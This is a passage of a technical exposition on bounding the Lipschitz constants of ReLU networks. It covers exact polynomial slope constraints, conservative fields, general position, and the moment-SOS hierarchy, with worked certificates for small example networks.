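The equation restricts $u$ to 0 or 1, so the factor $u-\tfrac12$ is either $-\tfrac12$ or $\tfrac12$. The inequality then forces $u=1$ when $z$ is positive and $u=0$ when $z$ is negative. At $z=0$ the inequality becomes $0\ge0$, so both values of $u$ satisfy it.

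Any description by polynomial equations and non-strict inequalities that is correct for all nonzero $z$ must allow both slopes at $z=0$. Such constraints always describe closed sets, which contain the limits of their own points. The pairs $(z,u)=(0.1,1),(0.01,1),\dots$ approach $(0,1)$, and the pairs $(-0.1,0),(-0.01,0),\dots$ approach $(0,0)$.

### The full problem

Take a network with $m$ hidden layers, input $x_0$ and hidden values $x_1,\dots,x_{m-1}$, and write $z_i=A_ix_{i-1}+b_i$ for the numbers that layer $i$ receives. With products of vectors taken entry by entry, the problem is to maximize

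$$t^\top A_1^\top \mathrm{diag}(u_1)\,A_2^\top \mathrm{diag}(u_2)\cdots A_m^\top\mathrm{diag}(u_m)\,c$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
&u_i(u_i-1)=0,\quad \left(u_i-\tfrac12\right)z_i\ge0 &&\text{for } i=1,\dots,m,\\
&x_i(x_i-z_i)=0,\quad x_i\ge z_i,\quad x_i\ge0 &&\text{for } i=1,\dots,m-1,\\
&\|t\|\le1,\quad x_0\text{ in the region.}
\end{aligned}$$

The objective is LiPopt's norm-gradient polynomial, which has degree $m+1$. Only the constraints are new, and those describing the network have degree at most 2. The outputs of the last hidden layer do not appear, because the gradient depends on that layer only through its slopes.

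For a local Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the input region is a box of radius $\varepsilon$ around a point $\bar x$, described by the inequality $(x_0-\bar x+\varepsilon)(x_0-\bar x-\varepsilon)\le0$ in each coordinate. A Euclidean ball is described by the single inequality $\|x_0-\bar x\|^2\le\varepsilon^2$.

A network for MNIST with one hidden layer of 500 neurons needs 2,068 variables, of which 784 are input variables, 784 are step variables and 500 are slopes. LiPopt needs 1,284 for the same network because it leaves out the input.

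For a global constant, the input should range over the whole space, but Chen and colleagues restrict it to a ball of radius 10 around the origin to avoid numerical problems. The result is therefore guaranteed to bound the Lipschitz constant only on that ball. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-20)$ is constant on the ball but has slope 1 for $x>20$.

### What the biases contribute

For the dead-zone network, the objective is $t(u_1+u_2)$, and the constraints that involve the input are

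$$\left(u_1-\tfrac12\right)(x-1)\ge0,\qquad \left(u_2-\tfrac12\right)(-x-1)\ge0.$$

If both slopes were 1, these would become $\tfrac12(x-1)\ge0$ and $\tfrac12(-x-1)\ge0$. Adding them gives $-1\ge0$, so the pattern $(1,1)$ is infeasible for every $x$. The optimum is therefore 1, the true constant, although a relaxation of the problem can still return a larger number. If both biases were 1, the sum would be $1\ge0$ and the optimum would be 2, again the true constant.

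The improvement also holds for local constants. On the interval from $-2$ to 2, the optimum of the full problem is 1, whereas LiPopt gives 2.

The constraints on hidden values also rule out impossible slopes in deeper networks. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1)$, whose formal constant is 1, the constraint $x_1\ge0$ on the first neuron's output makes the second neuron's input $-x_1-1$ negative. The second neuron's slope must therefore be 0, which makes the optimum 0.

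On a trained network the gain can be modest. For an MNIST classifier with 500 hidden neurons, Chen and colleagues certified 67.63 percent of the 10,000 test images against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. An earlier certificate with free slopes had reached 65 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the exact slopes, but they also used a higher-order relaxation, which may account for part of it.

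### Wrong gradients at the kinks

The objective comes from the chain rule, which holds for differentiable functions but can fail at a kink. For example, Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as $2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. PyTorch sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a derivative of 2 at $x=0$ instead of the correct value, 1.

Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, use the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$. At $x=0$, the convention $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)=0$ makes the ordinary chain rule return 0, although the derivative is 1. Their corrected chain rule fixes a direction and then uses one-sided derivatives in that direction. To the right of 0, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has slope 1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has slope 0, so the corrected rule returns 1.

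The polynomial problem instead allows either slope, 0 or 1, for each neuron whose input is zero, independently of the others, and maximizes over all combinations. A gradient that is too large only loosens the bound. But if the chain rule could miss the steepest true gradient, the bound would be invalid, so the method needs a proof that this never happens.

### Why the optimum is still an upper bound

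Chen and colleagues prove that, on any convex region, the optimum is at least the true Lipschitz constant. Their proof relies on conservative fields, which Bolte and Pauwels (2019) introduced in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* to analyze how training software differentiates networks.

A field of this kind assigns to every point $x$ a nonempty, closed and bounded set $D(x)$ of candidate gradients, and limits of candidates must again be candidates. It is conservative for $f$ if, along every sufficiently regular curve $x(t)$,

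$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x(t))=v^\top \dot x(t)\qquad\text{for every } v\in D(x(t))$$

at almost all times $t$. The candidates at a point may differ from one another, but they must all give the correct rate of change along any curve, except at a negligible set of times.

For a single ReLU, the candidate derivative $u$ is 1 for positive input, 0 for negative input, and either value at zero. Let the neuron's input $z(t)$ vary over time. When $z(t)\ne0$, the only candidate is correct. When $z(t)=0$ and $\dot z(t)\ne0$, the input leaves zero immediately, so such moments are isolated and therefore negligible. When $z(t)=0$ and $\dot z(t)=0$, both candidates correctly give the output a rate of change of $u\,\dot z(t)=0$.

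Bolte and Pauwels prove that multiplying conservative fields along a composition gives another conservative field. The chain rule with both slopes allowed at each kink therefore yields a conservative field for the whole network. The straight-line argument for differentiable functions then carries over, with candidate gradients $v(s)$ in place of the ordinary gradient. If $\bar L$ is the optimum of the polynomial problem, it gives

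$$|f(y)-f(x)|=\left|\int_0^1 v(s)^\top(y-x)\,ds\right|\le \bar L\,\|y-x\|.$$

A reviewer suggested a shorter proof to Chen and colleagues, arguing that a ReLU network is differentiable almost everywhere, so its steepest gradient already appears at differentiable points and the choice of gradient at the kinks should not matter. They accept this argument for ReLU networks but show that it fails for other functions. For example, the identity can be written as $\max\{y_1,y_2\}$ with $y_1=y_2=x$. Suppose the gradient of the maximum is set to $(1,0)$ when $y_1$ is larger, $(0,1)$ when $y_2$ is larger, and $(0,0)$ at ties, which is correct almost everywhere. Every $x$ produces a tie, so the chain rule returns 0 for every input, and the resulting bound would be 0 even though the identity's Lipschitz constant is 1.

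A conservative field for the maximum of two inputs cannot contain $(0,0)$ where the inputs tie. Allowing $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ there gives the correct derivative of 1 when both inputs increase at the same unit rate. This matters in practice for max pooling layers, which output the largest of several values.

### When the optimum is too large

Bolte and Pauwels also prove that a conservative field equals the ordinary gradient at almost every point. The exceptional points don't affect an integral, but a maximum may occur at one of them. For a constant function, Bolte and Pauwels give a conservative field that contains every number from 0 to 2 at $x=1$. The largest candidate gradient is 2, although the function has Lipschitz constant 0.

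The same thing happens in the shifted-identity network. Its constraints are

$$\left(u_1-\tfrac12\right)(x-1)\ge0,\qquad \left(u_2-\tfrac12\right)(1-x)\ge0,$$

and at $x=1$ both hold for any slopes. The solution $u_1=u_2=1$ is feasible, so the optimum is 2, while the function is $x-1$ and has constant 1. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, give this example. The description that Chen and colleagues call exact is indeed exact for each neuron's slope, but the product of exact slopes is not always a gradient of the network.

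Sbihi and colleagues also study a version of the problem that keeps every neuron away from its kink by replacing the slope inequality with $(u-\tfrac12)z\ge\eta$ for a small margin $\eta>0$. Only activation patterns that occur on an open set of inputs can satisfy this inequality, so the optimum is at most the true constant. For the shifted-identity network, the optimum equals 1 for every margin.

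For the ramp network, the pattern $(1,0)$ requires $x+1\ge2\eta$ and $1-x\ge2\eta$, so the optimum is 1 for margins up to $\tfrac12$ and 0 for larger ones. As the margin shrinks, the optimum rises in finitely many steps and then stays constant. A relaxation of this version is guaranteed to give an upper bound only if the margin is small enough, and the required size is not known in advance.

The value 2 is not entirely arbitrary, because changing the second bias of the shifted-identity network from 1 to 1.001 makes both neurons active between $x=1$ and $x=1.001$, where the function actually has slope 2.

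A similar change works for any network. At the point and slopes where the problem reaches its optimum, some neurons may receive exactly zero. We can shift the biases slightly, layer by layer from the first, so that each of these neurons receives a small positive number if its slope is 1 and a small negative one if its slope is 0. The chosen pattern then occurs on an open set of inputs, so the altered network's Lipschitz constant is at least the old optimum. Biases arbitrarily close to the given ones can therefore reach the optimum of the full problem, whereas the formal constant is the largest that any biases can produce.

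The edge of a region can have the same effect. The dead-zone network is constant on the interval from $-1$ to 1, so its local Lipschitz constant there is 0. But the interval includes $x=1$, where the first neuron's input is zero and its slope may be 1, so the optimum is 1. The true constant is 1 on any slightly larger interval.

### General position

To rule out coincidences between neurons, Jordan and Dimakis define a network with $d$ inputs to be in general position if, for every group of $k$ neurons, the points at which all $k$ receive exactly zero form a finite union of polytopes of dimension $d-k$, or no such points exist. In particular, no point may be a kink for more than $d$ neurons. With a single input, every neuron must have finitely many kinks and no two neurons may share one. The ramp and dead-zone networks satisfy the condition. The shifted-identity network violates it because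 both neurons have their kink at $x=1$.

For networks in general position, they prove that the chain rule gives exactly the generalized gradients. The generalized gradients at a point $x$ are the limits of ordinary gradients at points approaching $x$, together with all weighted averages of those limits. The largest norm that the chain rule can produce on an open region is therefore the true Lipschitz constant on that region.

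The main step of the proof is to count the linear pieces that meet at a point. If $k$ neurons receive zero there, general position ensures that $2^k$ full-dimensional pieces meet, one for each on/off combination of those neurons. This follows by adding the neurons one at a time, since the kink of each new neuron cuts every existing piece at the point in two. Every combination that the polynomial problem allows therefore gives the gradient of an actual piece next to the point. In the shifted-identity network, two neurons receive zero at $x=1$, but only two pieces meet there instead of four, and the combinations $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ correspond to neither piece.

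Jordan and Dimakis also prove that the networks outside general position form a set of measure zero among all choices of weights and biases. If every parameter except one neuron's bias is fixed, changing that bias moves the neuron's kinks, and only finitely many values make them coincide with other neurons' kinks in a way that violates general position. A network whose parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution is therefore in general position with probability 1.

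However, some real networks are not typical draws. If a network has no biases, every neuron receives zero at the input $x=0$, so every activation pattern is feasible there. On any region that contains the origin, the optimum of the full problem therefore equals the formal constant, and the extra variables and constraints do not tighten the bound. For example, Kakade and Lee's formula for the identity has an optimum of 2 but a true Lipschitz constant of 1.

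For networks without biases, Sbihi and colleagues' version with a margin has the same optimum for every positive margin when the region is the whole space, because scaling the input by a positive factor scales what every neuron receives by the same factor. If the inputs for which any neuron receives zero also form a set of measure zero, this optimum is the true global Lipschitz constant.

General position is sufficient for equality but not necessary. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ has two neurons with the same kink, yet the optimum of its polynomial problem and its true Lipschitz constant are both 2.

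### A second description of the slope

The group that wrote the 2020 paper later used a different description of the slope. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, deal with equilibrium networks, whose hidden layer takes its own output as part of its input. For a neuron that receives $z$, they require

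$$s(s-1)\le0,\qquad sz\ge0,\qquad (s-1)z\ge0.$$

The slope $s$ must be 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative, but it can take any value from 0 to 1 when $z=0$. Sbihi and colleagues show that allowing intermediate slopes does not change the optimum for ordinary networks. As with the formal constant, slopes of 0 and 1 are enough to reach the maximum.

A relaxation can nevertheless give different bounds for the two descriptions. The simplest semidefinite relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new unknown. If a neuron's input is known to be $-2$, the inequality $(u-\tfrac12)(-2)\ge0$ in the 2020 description only gives $u\le\tfrac12$. The equation $u^2=u$ no longer excludes $u=\tfrac12$, because a separate unknown has replaced $u^2$. The relaxation therefore allows $u=\tfrac12$ even though the neuron is certainly off. In the equilibrium description, $-2s\ge0$ gives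 $s=0$.

For networks with one hidden layer, the equilibrium description never gives a worse bound than the 2020 description in this relaxation. Averaging $sz\ge0$ and $(s-1)z\ge0$ gives $(s-\tfrac12)z\ge0$, the inequality in the 2020 description. The weaker condition $s^2\le s$ does not loosen the bound, because increasing the unknown that stands for $s^2$ until equality holds keeps the matrix positive semidefinite.

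Higher-order relaxations also multiply constraints by squares, which removes much of the difference. Multiplying $(u-\tfrac12)z\ge0$ by $u^2$ and using $u^2=u$ gives $\tfrac12uz\ge0$, and multiplying it by $(1-u)^2$ gives $\tfrac12(u-1)z\ge0$. The 2020 description thus implies both inequalities of the equilibrium description, but a relaxation benefits from them only if it includes these products or the user adds the inequalities.

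### Activations without a polynomial description

The same approach works for any activation function made of finitely many polynomial pieces, such as the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. It also works for max pooling, because $\max\{y_1,y_2\}=y_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1-y_2)$.

Functions built from exponentials, such as the exponential linear unit, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, cannot be described exactly by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. For the exponential linear unit, one can instead use LiPopt's constraint $0\le u\le1$. Magron and Wang (2022) point out in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* that this constraint is much coarser than the exact description of ReLU.

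Bolte and Pauwels' theory of conservative fields also covers networks with hyperbolic activations, so the only difficulty is describing these activations with polynomials. For some of them, the slope is a polynomial in the neuron's output. The hyperbolic tangent with output $y$, for example, has slope $1-y^2$. Only the relation between the neuron's input and output then needs an approximation, such as polynomial inequalities that hold over the region of interest.

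## The moment-SOS hierarchy, order by order

Chen and colleagues' polynomial problem describes the slopes exactly, but it is NP-hard. The moment-SOS hierarchy, which Jean Lasserre introduced in 2001, replaces such a problem with a sequence of semidefinite programs. Each program gives an upper bound, and the bounds improve as the programs grow. SOS stands for sums of squares, which appear in the certificates for these bounds.

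### From points to distributions

The problem is to maximize a polynomial $p$ over the set $K$ of points satisfying $g_1(x)\ge0,\dots,g_m(x)\ge0$. Instead of a single point, one can choose a probability distribution on $K$ and maximize the average of $p$. The maximum is the same because an average cannot exceed the largest value of $p$ on $K$, and a distribution that puts all its probability on a maximizing point attains that value.

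This change makes the problem linear. Let $E[q]$ be the average of a polynomial $q$. Then $E[3x_1x_2-x_1^2]=3E[x_1x_2]-E[x_1^2]$, so the objective depends only on the averages of monomials, which are the moments of the distribution. We can therefore treat the moments, instead of the distribution, as the unknowns.

The constraints are now the hard part. There are infinitely many moments, and not every list of numbers consists of the moments of some distribution on $K$. For example, no distribution has $E[x]=2$ and $E[x^2]=3$, because the variance $E[x^2]-E[x]^2$ would be $-1$. The hierarchy keeps only the moments up to a certain degree and imposes conditions that all true moments satisfy. Some lists that satisfy these conditions are not the moments of any distribution on $K$, so the result is a relaxation.

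### Moment and localizing matrices

The conditions hold for every distribution on $K$ because squares are nonnegative and each $g_i$ is nonnegative on $K$. Therefore $E[q^2]\ge0$ and $E[g_iq^2]\ge0$ for every polynomial $q$.

For a relaxation of order $d$, the unknowns are the moments of degree at most $2d$, with $E[1]=1$. These moments determine $E[q^2]$ for every polynomial $q$ of degree at most $d$, so we can require $E[q^2]\ge0$ for all such $q$. The moment matrix $M_d$ has one row and one column for each monomial of degree at most $d$, and the entry in row $v_j$ and column $v_k$ is $E[v_jv_k]$. If $c$ is the vector of coefficients of $q$, then $c^\top M_d\,c=E[q^2]$, so these infinitely many inequalities hold exactly when $M_d$ is positive semidefinite.

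The localizing matrix of $g_i$ does the same for the second condition. Its entries are $E[g_iv_jv_k]$, and its rows and columns run over the monomials of degree at most $d-\omega_i$, which keeps every degree within $2d$. Here $\omega_i$ is half the degree of $g_i$, rounded up. For an equation $h=0$, the program requires $E[hq]=0$ for every $q$ with $\deg(hq)\le 2d$.

With two variables, the moment matrix of order 1 and the localizing matrix of $g=x_1-x_1^2$ at order 2 are

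$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&E[x_1]&E[x_2]\\E[x_1]&E[x_1^2]&E[x_1x_2]\\E[x_2]&E[x_1x_2]&E[x_2^2]\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}E[g]&E[gx_1]&E[gx_2]\\E[gx_1]&E[gx_1^2]&E[gx_1x_2]\\E[gx_2]&E[gx_1x_2]&E[gx_2^2]\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first entry of the second matrix is $E[x_1]-E[x_1^2]$, and all its other entries are likewise linear in the moments. The order-$d$ relaxation is therefore a semidefinite program:

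$$\rho_d=\max\ E[p]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[1]=1,\quad M_d\succeq0,\quad M_{d-\omega_i}(g_i)\succeq0\ \text{ for all } i,$$

where $\succeq0$ means positive semidefinite and $M_{d-\omega_i}(g_i)$ is the localizing matrix of $g_i$.

Since the moments of every distribution on $K$ satisfy these constraints, $\rho_d$ is at least the maximum of $p$ on $K$. The order-$(d+1)$ program contains all the constraints of the order-$d$ program, so $\rho_{d+1}\le\rho_d$.

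The order must be at least half the degree of every polynomial involved. The objective for a network with $m$ hidden layers has degree $m+1$, so the lowest possible order is 1 for one hidden layer and 2 for two or three.

### Order 1 and Shor's relaxation

When all polynomials have degree at most 2, the order-1 program is Shor's relaxation, which is older than the hierarchy. Each localizing matrix then has a single entry, so its constraint is just $E[g_i]\ge0$.

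At order 1, any positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in its top-left entry is the moment matrix of an actual distribution, for example a normal distribution with the corresponding mean and covariance. Shor's relaxation therefore optimizes over actual distributions but requires them to satisfy the constraints only on average, not at every point.

### Putinar's certificate

The program has a dual, which searches for a proof of an upper bound. Suppose one can write

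$$\lambda-p=\sigma_0+\sigma_1g_1+\dots+\sigma_mg_m,$$

where every $\sigma_i$ is a sum of squares of polynomials and no term on the right has degree above $2d$. Averaging both sides gives $\lambda-E[p]\ge0$, because the order-$d$ program requires each term on the right to have a nonnegative average. The number $\lambda$ is therefore an upper bound on $\rho_d$. It is also directly visible that $p\le\lambda$ on $K$, since every term on the right is nonnegative there. Chen and colleagues call this identity the order-$d$ Putinar certificate. For an equation $h=0$, the certificate may contain $\tau h$ with any polynomial $\tau$, whatever its sign.

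The smallest $\lambda$ with such a certificate is the value of the dual program. As in linear programming, one proves a bound by adding up nonnegative multiples of the constraints, which here are $E[q^2]\ge0$ and $E[g_iq^2]\ge0$. The multiples add up to exactly the sums of squares in the certificate.

Finding the certificate also means solving a semidefinite program. A polynomial $\sigma$ of degree $2d$ is a sum of squares exactly when $\sigma=v^\top Gv$ for some positive semidefinite matrix $G$, where $v$ lists the monomials of degree at most $d$. As in LiPopt, matching coefficients gives linear equations, here in the entries of the matrices $G$.

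The ramp network has a short certificate. With one input, the objective is linear in the step $t$, so it is enough to consider $t=1$ and $t=-1$. For $t=1$ the objective is $u_1-u_2$, and

$$1-(u_1-u_2)=(1-u_1)^2+u_2^2+(u_1-u_1^2)+(u_2-u_2^2).$$

The last two terms vanish because $u_i(u_i-1)=0$, so the right side is a sum of squares and the bound is 1. Exchanging $u_1$ and $u_2$ gives the certificate for $t=-1$, so order 1 is exact for this network.

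LiPopt's certificates multiply constraints with one another and use nonnegative numbers as weights. Putinar's certificate never multiplies two different constraints, but its weights are polynomials. It can therefore be worse at low order. Magron and Wang minimize $x_1x_2$ on the unit square, where the minimum is 0. With the constraints $x_1(1-x_1)\ge0$ and $x_2(1-x_2)\ge0$, they give an order-1 certificate for the lower bound $-\tfrac18$:

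$$x_1x_2+\tfrac18=\tfrac12\left(x_1+x_2-\tfrac12\right)^2+\tfrac12x_1(1-x_1)+\tfrac12x_2(1-x_2).$$

Krivine's linear program of degree 2 gives 0 at once, since $x_1x_2$ is one of its products.

### The dead-zone network at order 1

For the dead-zone network the objective is $t(u_1+u_2)$. The slopes are nonnegative, so $t=1$ is best. If the input lies between $-R$ and $R$ with $R\ge1$, the problem is to maximize $u_1+u_2$ subject to

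$$u_i(u_i-1)=0,\qquad \left(u_1-\tfrac12\right)(x-1)\ge0,\qquad \left(u_2-\tfrac12\right)(-x-1)\ge0,\qquad x^2\le R^2.$$

Its optimum is 1, while the formal Lipschitz constant is 2.

The problem has a symmetry that simplifies the order-1 program. Replacing $x$ by $-x$ and exchanging the two neurons changes nothing. Every solution therefore has a mirror image with the same value, and the average of the two is again a solution. It is enough to consider solutions that equal their own mirror image, for which

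$$E[x]=0,\qquad E[u_1]=E[u_2]=a,\qquad E[xu_1]=-E[xu_2]=b.$$

The equation $u_1^2=u_1$ gives $E[u_1^2]=a$. The rows and columns of the moment matrix that belong to $1$, $x$ and $u_1$ form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&a\\0&E[x^2]&b\\a&b&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant must be nonnegative, and $E[x^2]\le R^2$, so

$$b^2\le R^2a(1-a).$$

This inequality says that the covariance of $x$ and $u_1$ cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. The constraint on the first neuron's slope becomes

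$$E\left[\left(u_1-\tfrac12\right)(x-1)\right]=b-a+\tfrac12\ge0,$$

that is, $b\ge a-\tfrac12$. The second neuron gives the same condition by symmetry. For $a>\tfrac12$ the two inequalities combine to $(a-\tfrac12)^2\le R^2a(1-a)$. Since $a(1-a)=\tfrac14-(a-\tfrac12)^2$, this means

$$\left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2\le\frac{R^2}{4(1+R^2)}.$$

The objective is $2a$, so it is at most

$$1+\frac{R}{\sqrt{1+R^2}}.$$

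For $R=2$ this is about 1.894.

The program reaches this value when $x$ is $R$ or $-R$ with equal probability, $u_1=a+bx/R^2$, and $u_2=a-bx/R^2$, with the largest allowed $a$ and $b=a-\tfrac12$. For $R=2$, the first slope $u_1$ is about 1.171 when $x=2$ and about 0.724 when $x=-2$. Neither value is 0 or 1, but $u_1$ and $u_1^2$ both average 0.947. The slope constraint also holds only on average. The product $(u_1-\tfrac12)(x-1)$ is 0.671 at $x=2$ and $-0.671$ at $x=-2$, so it averages 0, which order 1 accepts.

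Now replace each slope inequality with the two inequalities from Chen and colleagues' description of equilibrium networks, which for the first neuron are

$$u_1(x-1)\ge0,\qquad (u_1-1)(x-1)\ge0.$$

Their averages are $b-a\ge0$ and $b-a+1\ge0$, and the first implies the second. The condition is now $b\ge a$ instead of $b\ge a-\tfrac12$. Combined with $b^2\le R^2a(1-a)$, it gives $a^2\le R^2a(1-a)$, hence $a\le R^2/(1+R^2)$. The bound is

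$$\frac{2R^2}{1+R^2},$$

which is 1.6 for $R=2$. The same kind of two-point distribution reaches it, with slopes $u_1=1.2$ at $x=2$ and $u_1=0.4$ at $x=-2$.

The dual side confirms the value 1.6 with an identity that one can check by multiplying out:

$$\begin{aligned}\tfrac85-u_1-u_2={}&\tfrac12\left(u_1+u_2-\tfrac85\right)^2+\tfrac12\left(u_1-u_2-\tfrac25x\right)^2\\&+\tfrac25\big[u_1(x-1)+u_2(-x-1)\big]+\tfrac2{25}(4-x^2)\\&+(u_1-u_1^2)+(u_2-u_2^2).\end{aligned}$$

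Both order-1 bounds improve on the formal constant but approach it quickly as the region grows. On the ball of radius 10 that Chen and colleagues use for global constants, the biases hardly affect the order-1 bounds.

| Inputs from $-R$ to $R$ | Order 1, one inequality per slope | Order 1, two inequalities per slope | Order 2 | Formal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R=2$ | 1.894 | 1.600 | 1 | 2 |
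| $R=5$ | 1.981 | 1.923 | 1 | 2 |
| $R=10$ | 1.995 | 1.980 | 1 | 2 |

### The dead-zone network at order 2

Write $g_1=(u_1-\tfrac12)(x-1)$ and $g_2=(u_2-\tfrac12)(-x-1)$ for the original slope constraints. Whenever both slopes are 0 or 1,

$$1-u_1-u_2=(u_1+u_2-1)^2(g_1+g_2).$$

There are only four cases to check.

| $(u_1,u_2)$ | $1-u_1-u_2$ | $(u_1+u_2-1)^2$ | $g_1+g_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
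| $(1,0)$ | $0$ | $0$ | $x$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $0$ | $0$ | $-x$ |
| $(1,1)$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $-1$ |

Two polynomials that agree in all four cases for every $x$ differ only by multiples of $u_1^2-u_1$ and $u_2^2-u_2$, and a certificate may include any such multiples. The identity is therefore a Putinar certificate for the bound 1, with the square $(u_1+u_2-1)^2$ as the weight of both constraints. Its terms have degree 4, so it is first available at order 2. The bound is exact because $x=2$, $u_1=1$, $u_2=0$ is feasible and gives the value 1.

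The certificate does not use the constraint $x^2\le R^2$, so the order-2 bound is 1 for every $R\ge1$ and for the whole real line. The global Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1.

The description with two inequalities per slope shows more clearly what order 2 adds. Multiplying $u_1(x-1)\ge0$ by $u_2^2$ and $u_2(-x-1)\ge0$ by $u_1^2$, and using $u_i^2=u_i$, gives $u_1u_2(x-1)\ge0$ and $u_1u_2(-x-1)\ge0$. Their sum is $-2u_1u_2\ge0$, so the two neurons cannot both be on. When both slopes are 1, adding the original constraints by hand gives a contradiction, and order 2 expresses this argument as a polynomial identity. Order 1 can add constraints only with constant weights, so it cannot restrict the addition to the case where both slopes are 1.

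Going to order 2 is not the only way to benefit from this product. If one adds $u_1u_2\le0$ to the order-1 program as an extra constraint, the bound is already 1, because

$$0\le E\big[(1-u_1-u_2)^2\big]=1-E[u_1+u_2]+2E[u_1u_2].$$

The moment matrix then keeps its four rows, whereas at order 2 it has ten.

### Convergence and its limit

The bounds converge to the maximum of $p$ on $K$ if the constraints satisfy the Archimedean condition, which requires that $N-\|x\|^2$ have a certificate of the form $\sigma_0+\sum\sigma_ig_i$ for some number $N$. This certificate proves algebraically that $K$ is bounded. Mihai Putinar proved in 1993 that, under this condition, every polynomial that is strictly positive on $K$ has a certificate of the same form with some finite degree. For any $\lambda$ above the maximum, $\lambda-p$ is strictly positive on $K$, so some order of the hierarchy proves the bound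 $\lambda$.

The condition is slightly stronger than boundedness, but one can always enforce it on a bounded set by adding a constraint $N-\|x\|^2\ge0$ that all points of $K$ satisfy anyway. For the ReLU problem on a bounded region, even this is unnecessary. The steps and inputs have explicit quadratic bounds. For a slope, $1-u^2=(1-u)^2+2(u-u^2)$. For a hidden value $y$ of a neuron that receives $z$,

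$$z^2-y^2=(z-y)^2+2y(z-y),$$

and the last term vanishes by the ReLU equation. Bounds on one layer thus pass to the next.

As the order grows, the hierarchy converges to the optimum of the polynomial problem, which can exceed the Lipschitz constant. For the shifted-identity network, the bound is at least 2 at every order, although the true constant is 1. If one drops the input and keeps only the constraints $u_i(u_i-1)=0$, the hierarchy converges to the formal constant instead.

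### Reaching the optimum at a finite order

For many years the theory promised convergence only in the limit, while in numerical experiments the bound often became exact at a low order. Nie (2012), in *Optimality Conditions and Finite Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy*, explained the discrepancy. Under the Archimedean condition, some finite order is exact if three conditions hold at every optimal point:

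- The gradients of the constraints that hold with equality there are linearly independent.
- Every such inequality has a strictly positive Lagrange multiplier, which means that loosening it slightly would improve the optimum.
- The problem curves strictly downwards in every direction that keeps these constraints tight to first order.

For polynomials of given degrees, these conditions hold for all choices of coefficients outside a set of measure zero, so finite convergence is generic in this sense.

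ReLU problems are not typical of this space, however, because most of their coefficients are fixed, many at zero. The three conditions also imply that there are only finitely many optimal points, but in the dead-zone problem every $x$ between 1 and $R$ is optimal, with $u_1=1$ and $u_2=0$. The same happens whenever the steepest gradient belongs to a linear piece of the network, since every input in that piece is then optimal. Nie's theorem therefore does not explain why order 2 is exact for the dead-zone network.

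Nie notes that the hierarchy is exact at a finite order whenever the equations among the constraints have only finitely many real solutions. This covers all problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. For $n$ such variables, order $n$ is always enough, because if $\lambda$ is the maximum of the objective $p$, some polynomial $q$ of degree at most $n$ equals $\sqrt{\lambda-p}$ at each of the $2^n$ points, so $\lambda-p=q^2$ there.

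The exact ReLU problem also has the continuous input as a variable, but a similar argument works for one hidden layer. With $n$ neurons, order $n+1$ is exact in the largest-coordinate and Euclidean norms, whether the inputs range over the whole space, a box or a ball. For each activation pattern, a product of $n$ factors $u_j$ or $1-u_j$ equals 1 at this pattern and 0 at all others. Multiplying an identity by the square of this product restricts it to the pattern. If some input produces the pattern, possibly at a kink, the objective is linear in the step, and an order-1 certificate bounds it. If no input does, the slope constraints are inconsistent linear inequalities in the input, so nonnegative multiples of them add up to a negative constant, which can offset any excess of the objective over the bound. Summing over all patterns gives a certificate of degree $2n+2$.

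The dead-zone identity is a case of this argument where order 2 already suffices. In general the guarantee has no practical value, because the moment matrix at order $n+1$ has more rows than there are activation patterns, so checking the patterns one by one would take less computation.

The hierarchy can also fail to converge at any finite order. Nie's example is minimizing the Motzkin polynomial $x_1^2x_2^2(x_1^2+x_2^2-3x_3^2)+x_3^6$ over the unit ball. The polynomial is nonnegative everywhere and its minimum is 0, but no order gives the bound 0. *On the hardness of deciding the finite convergence of Lasserre hierarchies* (2024) shows that deciding whether a given problem has finite convergence is computationally hard.

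### The flat-rank test

The moment matrix from an order-$d$ program can show that the program's bound is already exact. If a distribution is concentrated on $k$ points, its moment matrix has rank at most $k$ at every order, because each point contributes a matrix of rank 1. Conversely, suppose the solution's matrix $M_s$, for some $s\le d$, has the same rank as the smaller matrix $M_{s-r}$, where $r$ is the lowest order the problem allows. Then the moments in $M_s$ are those of an actual distribution on feasible points, and the number of points equals the rank. Each point is optimal, so the bound is exact.

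An example in Magron and Wang's book maximizes $(x_1-1)^2+(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_2-3)^2$ under the condition that each of the three squares is at most 1. Order 1 gives 3, as if all three squares could be 1 at once. Order 2 gives 2, and both $M_1$ and $M_2$ have rank 3. The dependencies between the columns of $M_2$ give the equations

$$x_1^2=3x_1-2,\qquad x_1x_2=2x_1+2x_2-4,\qquad x_2^2=5x_2-6,$$

whose three solutions, $(1,2)$, $(2,2)$ and $(2,3)$, are the optimal points.

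Nie (2011) proves in *Certifying Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy via Flat Truncation* that, under generic assumptions, the test succeeds at some order exactly when the hierarchy has finite convergence. The result assumes finitely many optimal points, which ReLU problems usually do not have. For the dead-zone network with $R>1$, a distribution spread over all optimal points gives $M_2$ rank 5, while $M_1$ has only four rows. Interior-point solvers tend to return a solution of the highest possible rank, which would fail the test even though the bound of 1 is exact.

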